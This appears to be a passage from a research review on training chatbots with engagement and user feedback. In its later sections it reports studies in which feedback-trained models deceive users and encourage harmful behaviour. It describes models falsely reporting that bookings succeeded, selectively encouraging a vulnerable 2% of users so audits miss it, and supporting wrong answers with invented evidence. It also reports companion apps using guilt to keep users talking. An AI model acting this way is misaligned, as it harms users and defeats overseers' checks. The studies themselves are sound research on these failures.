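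Later work on Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, also found a difference between using a score to choose replies and training on it. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) predicted many kinds of user behavior, such as agreement, insight and return visits, and combined 26 of these predictions into one score. In simulated conversations, using the score to choose the best of several replies worked well. Reinforcement learning on the same score lengthened replies from 116 to 253 words, mostly with padding, and made simulated users more likely to disengage.

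### Is engagement evidence of value?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the case for engagement in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "People use stuff that's valuable for them," he said, arguing that when a designer thinks a habit is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right. Chai Research takes a similar view on its blog, where it treats user experience, engagement and retention as improving together.

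There is a good argument for training chatbots for engagement. Annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share the tastes of a teenager who wants to talk to a sarcastic pirate. People who return to a chatbot give up time they could spend on something else, which suggests they value it. Zhu and colleagues add that nobody can benefit from a mental health service they have stopped using. They cite research in which people who used Ash more also saw their depression scores improve more, though people who are getting better may be more inclined to keep using it.

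Patel objected that people who use TikTok might not say they are happy with how much time they spend on it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides a more specific counterexample from companion apps. A language model played the user in short chats with popular apps and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app answered with guilt, a teasing hint or some other emotional pressure to stay. Chai's rate was 13.5%. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and the increase was driven by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

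Those extra messages would count as an improvement on a depth metric, but retention might not improve, because the same tactics made participants more likely to say they would quit the app. De Freitas and colleagues did not study how the apps were trained, so their results don't show that optimizing for engagement produced the behavior. De Freitas also found in earlier research that AI companions can reduce loneliness.

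In the Ash simulations, choosing replies only for how likely the user was to agree achieved 95% of the predicted retention gain from the combined 26-signal score. A company that looked only at retention could hardly have distinguished the flattering chatbot from the balanced one, even though simulated users wrote shorter messages to the flattering one and revealed less about their distress. Rewarding long user messages was no safer, because it encouraged people to dwell on their problems. Slingshot released a model trained on the combined score. In a test with about 6,700 users per group, it raised the share who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether those users' symptoms improved.

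A larger gap in the Chai and Meta papers is that none of them reported whether users became less lonely, slept worse, saw their friends less or were glad afterwards about the time they had spent. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries, stars and retention. Han and colleagues measured hearts, along with helpfulness and safety scores. Nie and colleagues measured activity and the style, safety and accuracy of answers. It is harder to ask users how they are doing than to count what they do in the app, which records every return visit automatically. Zhu and colleagues explain that they couldn't track depression scores at scale because questionnaires are a burden and the people who keep answering them are not typical.

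## What users' ratings and replies reveal: studies of real conversations, 2023 to 2026

Chai and Meta could study their own users, but most researchers have no product from which to collect logs. Since 2023 they have relied mainly on two public collections of about a million conversations each, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They can use these to test whether developers can learn anything from users' reactions that they can't learn from paid annotators' judgments.

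### Two public collections

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers put a free chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anyone could use it without an account after agreeing to let the researchers publish the conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August 2023 through Chatbot Arena and a demonstration of Vicuna, an open model. About half were with one version of Vicuna.

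Neither collection is a representative sample of ChatGPT users. About 30% of WildChat's conversations came from Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, compared with 22% from the United States. In a sample of 1,000 opening messages in English, 62% asked for help with writing or similar tasks and only 7% were about coding. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, revealed a large group of WildChat users who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Over 10% of WildChat's user messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of two automatic classifiers, mostly for sexual content.

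Coding was the main topic in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and some groups of nearly identical prompts appeared to come from scripts. Many users were testing models rather than trying to get something done. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge spikes of traffic that isn't conversation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the data from before September 2024. Much of what outsiders know about users' feedback therefore concerns models from 2023 and 2024.

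### Who bothers to give feedback

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, and 80% of them satisfy the user. One percent of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 4% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The company gets 80 thumbs-ups from the 8,000 satisfied users and 80 thumbs-downs from the 2,000 dissatisfied ones. Half of the ratings are positive, although four out of five answers were good. In general,

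$$\text{positive share} = \frac{s\,u}{s\,u + (1-s)\,d}$$

where *s* is the share of satisfied users, *u* is the share of them who click thumbs-up, and *d* is the share of dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down.

This is selection bias, which arises when people who respond differ from people who don't. If the click rates *u* and *d* never changed, the company could still use the ratings to compare two versions of the chatbot. But suppose a new version satisfies the same 80% of users and is so cheerful that 2% of them click thumbs-up. The positive share rises to 67%. At the old click rates, the share would reach 67% only if satisfaction rose to 89%. The ratings alone can't show which happened. To find out, the company would have to survey a random sample of users and get answers from most of them.

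Neither public collection includes thumbs ratings, so researchers have looked for feedback in users' next messages. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* reports about 15 negative examples for every positive one. It suggests this is because correcting the model may get users a better answer, while thanking it gets them nothing. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how many answers were bad. Thanks don't always mean the answer was good either, since people sometimes thank a chatbot that has failed.

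### Finding feedback in replies

To see how common such feedback is, one of that paper's researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had more than one exchange. Removing the offensive and non-English ones left 223, of which 77 contained feedback, 101 pieces in total. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37 cases, asked for something that was missing in 24, told the model it was wrong in 31 (with a correction in 18 of those), and gave praise in nine.

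The researchers then had a language model search for the same categories. It found 58 of the 101 pieces, along with 76 passages that the human reader had not counted. At that error rate, fewer than half of the 170,000 pieces it extracted from the full collection would be real feedback. Some of the errors are debatable. After the model had explained what it was, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?", which could be a new question or a sign that the explanation was incomplete. When the researchers dropped the categories and asked only for signs of satisfaction, the model marked 693 passages, none of which matched the human reader's.

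To test whether the data were useful, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 answers that had apparently earned praise. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the original pre-trained model in 78% of comparisons. The figure was 75% for a model trained on the same number of random conversations, so most of the gain came from learning to behave like a chatbot. Using KTO to add answers that drew complaints as bad examples raised the 78% to 79%.

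Other estimates of how common feedback is vary widely, even for the same collection. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 17% were negative, 1% were positive and the rest were neither. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also counted messages that refined or clarified the request, and its figures imply that 36% of follow-ups contained such feedback and 2% contained praise. Liu and colleagues annotated 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the second message of 30.

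The studies differ mainly in how they define feedback. A user who gets a chart and then asks for a y-axis label may be complaining that the label is missing or just moving on to the next step of the work. Automatic methods also perform poorly on full conversations. The best one Liu and colleagues tried found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked.

### Noisy feedback or unreliable judges

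Liu and colleagues concluded that this feedback is informative about users but noisy as a training signal. Part of the problem was that some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, which made the prompts that led to praise slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users also praised the model to coax it into going further. A model trained to earn more praise could therefore learn to refuse less often.

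Complaints were also less useful than expected. For each of 1,000 LMSYS questions that had led to complaints, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers, one after reading the complaint and one from the question alone. A reward model that could see the complaint preferred the first answer only 48% of the time. In training, the content of complaints didn't improve results on the harder of two benchmarks. On that benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen questions were also slightly better training data than its answers to questions that had led to complaints. The benefit came from using a stronger model rather than from knowing where the old one had failed.

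Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model plant errors in them. One type of error removed an essential detail, so that a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete all accounts. Another model then tried to improve each answer, either with or without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix it. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 pieces of real feedback:

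| Model improving the answer | Planted errors fixed without feedback | With feedback | Real complaints resolved without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two improved answers. When the feedback was real and only the answer written with it solved the problem, the judge chose that answer in just 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Answers written without feedback more often had improvements in style, which the judge seemed to favor. The judge also did worse on errors that a similar model could not fix by itself. If this is right, the 48% that Liu and colleagues measured may partly reflect a reward model that couldn't identify the better answer.

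The experiment with planted errors is convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong. The results on real feedback are weaker. An answer counted as a success if it did what the complaint asked, which favors a model that has read the complaint. The automatic verdicts on this data also agreed poorly with a human annotator's (kappa 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The larger model resolved 70% of the real complaints without reading them, so a model can fix much of what users point out without their feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they haven't shown that learning from one user's correction improves answers to the next user.

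### Training on what users write back

Researchers have tried several ways to turn replies into training data. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, built the preferred and rejected answers that DPO needs:

1. GPT-4 checks each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision.
2. If a message shows dissatisfaction, the answer before it becomes the rejected one.
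3. GPT-4 summarizes what the user seems to want, for example concise and direct answers.
4. GPT-4 answers the original message again with this summary and a reminder to be safe. The result becomes the preferred answer.
5. The model in training first imitates the preferred answers, then trains on the pairs with DPO.

This produced 20,281 pairs from 148,715 conversations. The users never saw the preferred answers, so nobody knows whether they would have liked them better.

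Jin and colleagues, at Meta, had the model they were training rewrite its own answers in light of users' complaints, and added a summary of what each user had wanted in earlier conversations. In their main test, OpenAI's o3 judged answers on behalf of 100 WildChat users. The trained model beat ChatGPT's original answers 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. A model trained on rewrites made without the complaints reached 46.3%, so including the complaints helped. Ten human participants preferred the trained model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons.

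These gains depended on quality filters, including a conventional reward model that discarded rewrites scoring below the original answer. Without filtering, the improvement was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Jin and colleagues also raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but with simulated users. Those users' complaints came from human annotators' marks on each step of a solution, so the result is evidence for annotation rather than for feedback from real users.

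Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on users' reactions instead. A language model sorted follow-up messages into rejection, correction, neutral, engagement and explicit satisfaction. The researchers dropped most of the neutral ones and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4. For a conversation and answer *x*, the reward model estimates the probability that the user's reaction *y* is above each level, and adds these up:

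$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x)$$

If an answer has a 90% chance of doing better than rejection, a 60% chance of doing better than correction and a 10% chance of earning explicit satisfaction, it scores 2.6. Unlike scores from paired comparisons, these scores are meant to be comparable across prompts.

Users sometimes complain when a model rightly refuses a request, so Peng and colleagues had a language model look for justified refusals and correct their labels. It changed only 572 of about 186,000 examples. With these corrections, a small version of the reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them. But its accuracy at picking the helpful answer to a harmless question fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The "engagement" level is also questionable because it counts a relevant follow-up question as a good sign, and Bing's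 engineers learned that people also ask more when the first answer was poor.

The newest method needs no labels, rewrites or reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how probable the model's answer was originally with how probable it is once the model has seen the user's reply. For the *i*-th token of the answer, the training signal is

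$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model originally gave that token, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability it gives the same token after also reading the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive value more probable and those with a negative value less probable.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the comma's probability falls from 60% to 3% once the complaint is added to the model's context, its value is log 0.03 − log 0.6, or about −3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 80% to 88%, its value is about +0.1. Training therefore makes the extra words less likely and leaves the correct answer almost unchanged. When the user changes the subject instead of complaining, the values are close to zero and the model barely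 changes. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from a version of itself that has the user's reply as extra context.

The gains were modest for most models. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main tests after training on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. With 14,000 random WildChat conversations, it improved less, and its score on difficult math and coding questions fell slightly, from 14.0% to 13.4%. The smaller Qwen3-4B also got worse on those questions. Because the training treats whatever the user writes as reliable, a hostile user could teach the model bad behavior, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method alone cannot distinguish hostile users from others.

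All four projects used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers to 805 questions against those of a reference model. The scores below are win rates in percent, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The last column gives the closest alternative that did not use the content of users' feedback.

| Training method | Starting model | Before | After | Closest alternative |
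|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrites | Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrites | Qwen 2 7B | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 |
| Jin and colleagues, rewrites | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 | 35.2 | 34.7 |
| Peng and colleagues, reward model | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 41.3 | 37.9 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, self-distillation | Qwen3-8B | 49.3 | 51.9 | Not reported |

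The rows are not comparable with one another. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has two different starting scores. But in the four rows that include a comparison, most of the improvement was possible without reading what users wrote. Shi and colleagues write that their data consistently outperformed UltraFeedback, a dataset based on GPT-4's preferences, but for Qwen 2, the version of their data with GPT-4's answers did slightly worse than UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval may understate the value of feedback, because its questions include no history of what the user wants, and its judge may miss the same corrections that Gemini missed. The larger gap in Meta's own test, 52.0% against 46.3%, supports the first explanation.

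### Users compared with annotators

Users' clearest advantage over annotators is their number. Anthropic's widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness has 338,704 conversations but only 143 annotators, according to Zheng and colleagues. Variety among people helps. Jin and colleagues got better results from training on data from 1,268 users than on the same amount of data from ten, and Peng and colleagues found the same for reward models. Users' advantage over good annotation is smaller in the range of topics. WildChat scored 0.865 on a measure of how much conversations differ from one another, compared with 0.848 for HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings.

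Users also know what they were trying to do, and sometimes they find out whether it worked. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this knowledge to train an autocomplete model that suggests code to developers at the Chinese company Tencent. The system records the code before and after the cursor and waits until the developer moves on. Another model then trims the code now in the gap to a length that a person can check in seconds, and the system treats the result as the answer the autocomplete model should have given. Training on this data raised the share of suggestions that developers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%. Some of that gain may have come from suggestions being easier to check. Still, a developer who has to make the program run is probably a better judge of that code than an annotator who sees one fragment.

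In other areas the user knows less than the annotator would. Someone who asks which medicines are safe to combine usually can't spot a wrong answer, so they won't complain about it. Annotators can also check sources and write a better answer than any model gave, whereas users who vote can only choose among the answers they see. Zheng and colleagues trained one model on 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by user votes, and another on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, chosen without votes. The second scored higher on a standard test (6.03 out of 10, compared with 5.86), although it also had more text to learn from.

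Organic feedback is cheap for a company that already has users, but the company still has to pay for models to read every conversation, and most of the text contains nothing useful. For researchers outside companies, collecting the feedback is also expensive. Zhao and colleagues had to suspend their free GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of money.

Annotators are more consistent than users because they follow the same guidelines, but they still often disagree. When Shi and colleagues gave annotators a list of what a user wanted and asked which of two answers fit it better, the annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time. Users have no guidelines, and some of their disagreement reflects real differences in what they want. Of 5,000 WildChat users, 36% seemed to prefer concise answers and 50% detailed ones, so averaging the two preferences would suit neither group. Don-Yehiya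 and colleagues used a model to check which complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 48% did. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it has to be vegan, the first answer was not wrong, and the next person who asks may not want a vegan recipe.

In paid annotation, the company's guidelines largely decide whose preferences count, whereas organic feedback gives more influence to people who write often and complain readily, unless the developer limits their influence. WildChat's users wanted a serious tone more often than a casual one, by 85% to 5%, but this may reflect who uses a free tool on a developers' site more than what people in general want. Shi and colleagues chose test cases with typical preferences, so their results provide little evidence about users with unusual needs. Developers also have to reject some preferences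 outright, such as a wish for fewer justified refusals. Peng and colleagues, with their classifier, made this kind of judgment when they corrected 572 labels against the users' stated wishes.

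## Manipulation and feedback loops: what theory and simulations predicted

Studies of stored conversations treat users' reactions as information about the answers, but a chatbot also affects the people who react to it. Training that rewards approval can therefore reward changing people until they approve more easily. Even without that incentive, the feedback loop between a model and its training data may make small errors grow from one version to the next.

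### A reward for changing people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the incentive with Bob, a man who doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first one earns a reward of −100, and each later one earns 100. The total is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that maximizes the total over three or more steps will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start.

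The system in this example maximizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{m_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the system's action at step *t*, *s<sub>t</sub>* and *s<sub>t+1</sub>* are the situations before and after it, and *m<sub>t</sub>* is the person's state of mind. *R* is the rating that a person in that state of mind would give, and *H* is the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. The system's actions influence *m<sub>t</sub>* too, so it can raise the sum by doing what the person wants or by changing what the person wants.

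Carroll and colleagues prove that influencing a person becomes the best strategy over a long enough time horizon if the influenced person would give higher ratings on average in the long run. Their proof covers a fairly broad class of cases in which the person has two possible states of mind.

A short horizon removes some of these incentives, because the system never collects the later rewards, but it creates others. Clickbait gets a click now and loses users' trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. The same trade-off applies to chatbots. A thumbs-up rates one answer and misses most later harm. Tracking whether users return a month later would reveal some of that harm, but training on return visits also rewards making users dependent.

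Another approach is to specify which of a person's changing preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight options and found problems with all of them:

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so winning the person over by any means pays off |
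| Those the person has at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
| Those at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system may be unable to do anything useful |
| Only the immediate reaction | Clickbait pays off, and the system can't plan |
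| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must prefer the system to its absence | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

People rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them, so ordinary training on human feedback resembles judging the answer by the preferences they end up with.

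Bob's case seems clear only because of the story. The same numbers could result from influence that most people would welcome, as when someone dislikes exercise until they take it up, so a company can't identify the bad cases from the ratings alone.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Carroll's examples describe what a perfect optimizer would do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training would find such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with safety training, and repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising:

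1. The model talks with simulated users. The experiments drew on 128,000 opening situations.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates the answers.
3. Conversations with especially good ratings count as thumbs-ups, and those with especially bad ratings as thumbs-downs.
4. The model trains on these labels with KTO, and the updated model starts the next round.

The researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

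| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for something harmful, such as using drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, question the trip, or ask for more details as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks and nudge the user toward it |
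| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

The booking result is the easiest to imagine in a real product because it doesn't require unusual users. People tend to give a bad rating when told that a booking failed and a good one when told that it worked. Someone who can't see the failed attempt can't tell a true report of success from a lie, so lying gets better ratings than admitting failure until the person discovers at the airport that there is no booking.

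In the therapy setting, by contrast, it is unrealistic for every user to reward encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions in which most users rated such answers badly and a minority rewarded them. The background descriptions of the minority implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

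The model gets the highest ratings by identifying the 2% of users who would approve of encouragement and encouraging only them, since the other 98% would disapprove. This targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If a model misbehaves only with 2% of users, an auditor who reads conversations with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

### Why the safeguards fell short

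Williams and colleagues first tried adding publicly available safety datasets to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behavior in the therapy setting fell only a little. The model did score better on standard safety tests, so a company that relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using the removed conversations as bad examples. These filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognize as misconduct.

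The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and politics, GPT-4o-mini removed much of the harmful material, but training on the borderline conversations that remained still made the model consistently harmful. In booking and advice, GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect the problem.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when all the simulated users had rewarded bad behavior. When only 2% had done so, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. These tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behavior. Tests for manipulation itself may have a similar weakness, since *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that how models rank for manipulation in one task doesn't carry over to others. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious answers to the kinds of prompts used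 in training, which usually only the company can do.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. They also caution that written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers.

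### The objection that the users were simulated

The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward the same things. In the advice setting, Williams and colleagues programmed users who took the harmful action to have a good experience, which they call unrealistic. The simulation also provided far more feedback than a real product would. At Meta AI's rate of about one heart per 1,000 answers, ten million answers would produce about 200 hearts from a susceptible 2% of users, spread over every subject they talked about. A real company would also combine ratings with rewards for accuracy and safety.

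Williams and colleagues reply that repeated training on real people would be expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They also argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users gives feedback that encourages harm. It is reasonable to assume that such a minority exists, given that BlenderBot had hostile users and some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M praised harmful answers.

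Experiments with real people support parts of the argument. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long texts, using a reward model built from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and earned more money for judging correctly. They approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a programming task that rewarded passing two simple tests, training also made wrong programs harder for people to spot.

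Nobody designed the Chatbot Arena votes to reward deception, so this result is more relevant to ordinary training than the therapy experiments are. The evaluators worked under time pressure, but chatbot users often check answers even less.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of training on simulated ratings carry over to people. They trained a shopping assistant on ratings that a language model gave right after each conversation, then tested it on 200 people with preset requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution. People rated the assistant 3.74 out of 5 at first, but only 2.65 after learning whether the product met the requirement, and 64% of buyers regretted their purchase. Another version, trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, was rated 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards, and 23% of buyers regretted their purchase.

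A model can therefore learn from simulated raters to mislead real ones. However, the shoppers were playing a role with little at stake, and neither experiment tested whether a model learns to single out vulnerable people. The evidence for that comes from simulations. There is much stronger evidence that training on approval can teach a model to make bad answers look good.

### Retraining on data the model has shaped

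A model can also change its own training data without learning to manipulate anyone. If a bank predicts that a customer may not repay a loan and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. The bank's next model then trains on that default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because they help to bring about the outcome they predict. They describe repeated retraining as

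$$\theta_{t+1} = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{arg\,min}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ<sub>t</sub> stands for the weights of version *t*, *D*(θ<sub>t</sub>) for the data people produce while that version is in use, and ℓ for the loss on an example *z*. Each new version is the best one for the data that the previous version led people to produce. For a chatbot, these data would be conversations and ratings.

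Suppose half of a chatbot's users are beginners and half are experts, and a model predicts whether each user will want a detailed answer. When it predicts 50% for everyone, 70% of beginners and 30% of experts want detail. But the prediction affects what users get used to, and so what they want. For every 10 points the prediction for a group rises above 50%, another 2% of that group come to want detail, and for every 10 points it falls below 50%, 2% fewer do. After the first retraining, the model predicts 70% for beginners, and 74% of them want detail. The next version predicts 74%, and 74.8% want it. With further retraining, both the prediction and the share of beginners who want detail settle at 75%.

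At that point the model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining would produce the same model. Its prediction for beginners is exactly right, but the model caused five of the 25 points above 50%. Accuracy therefore can't show whether a model has learned people's preferences or changed them.

The stable model also has higher error than one that exaggerates how many beginners want detail. Under the usual squared-error loss, error is lowest when the model predicts 83%. Only 77% would then want detail, but the exaggeration would make beginners more predictable, which reduces the average error. Retraining on past data doesn't optimize for this effect, but a system that optimized the effects of its own predictions would exaggerate, for the same reason that Bob's system shows him conspiracy theories.

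Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

- ε measures how strongly the data react when the model changes.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A positive value, which mathematicians call strong convexity, means the loss has a single clear minimum.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the data change. It has nothing to do with the β in the KL penalty.

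Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to about a thousandth of what it was. If people react too strongly to the model, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, outcomes are always the opposite of what the model predicts, so retraining alternates between two models forever. Chatbot users who tire of whichever style is current could have a similar effect.

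The theorem does not guarantee convergence for chatbots, because the losses of large neural networks are not strongly convex. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that if any one of the three assumptions fails, convergence may still happen but is not guaranteed. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by letting the data depend on a network's predictions rather than its weights.

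Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining on data from several earlier versions of a model converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. But Meta got more engagement from recent prompts, so a company that uses older data to make retraining more stable may lose some performance.

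### Interests that feed on themselves

Perdomo's framework assumes that releasing the same model twice would produce the same data both times. People remember, however, and their interests can build up over months. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, at DeepMind, studied this for recommendations. In the simplest version of their model, a user's interest *u* in an item changes each time the system shows it:

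$$u_{t+1} = (1+k)\,u_t + b$$

The number *k* determines how current interest affects later interest, and *b* is a constant drift. If *b* is zero and interest starts at 1, then with *k* = 0.1 it grows to about 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. With *k* = −0.1, it fades toward zero. Jiang and colleagues also proved that, even with random variation, interest almost surely goes to one extreme or the other if each change is limited in size and strong likes and dislikes both tend to get stronger.

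The choice of recommender determines how quickly this happens. In simulations where the system showed five of 100 items at a time, four of the five recommendation methods soon kept showing the same five items. Picking items at random avoided this, but users' interests still drifted slowly. A system given the user's exact interests drove them to extremes faster than systems that had to learn them, so better predictions can make the problem worse.

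The best remedies were to keep trying random items and adding new ones at a steady rate, so that the system didn't have to keep showing any item forever. Both are hard to apply to a chatbot. It already writes a new answer every time, but thousands of new answers can share the same flattering tone.

The model has clear limits. Nobody can observe interests directly, and studies of real recommenders disagree about whether they narrow what people see. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) also criticizes the model for treating users and items as independent, because many recommenders work by finding similarities among them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this limit too.

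### The lock-in hypothesis

Recommenders usually personalize, so the loop runs separately for each user. A chatbot trained on everyone's feedback can spread one group's beliefs to all the others. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this could make a whole population settle on a false belief. A user tells the chatbot their opinion, the company trains on it, and the chatbot later repeats it. If the user takes this as independent confirmation, they count their own opinion twice. The next round of training then picks up their increased confidence.

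In the paper's mathematical model, *N* − 1 users and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown number. The users make their own noisy measurements, and the chatbot learns only from the users. Beliefs lock in on a wrong value if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where λ<sub>1</sub> is the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief and λ<sub>2</sub> is the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the right answer.

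The condition looks easy to meet, but the weights would probably shrink as the number of users grows, because people give less weight to a poll of five million strangers than to a talk with five friends. Real chatbots also learn from sources other than their users' opinions, and people sometimes check facts. Qiu and colleagues don't settle how much these factors counteract the loop.

They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy held an opinion taken from an online debate forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that had read all the opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions moved toward one extreme and stayed there. This shows that the process can happen among language models told to trust an authority. Real people may be more stubborn, and they encounter new evidence, which the simulation left out.

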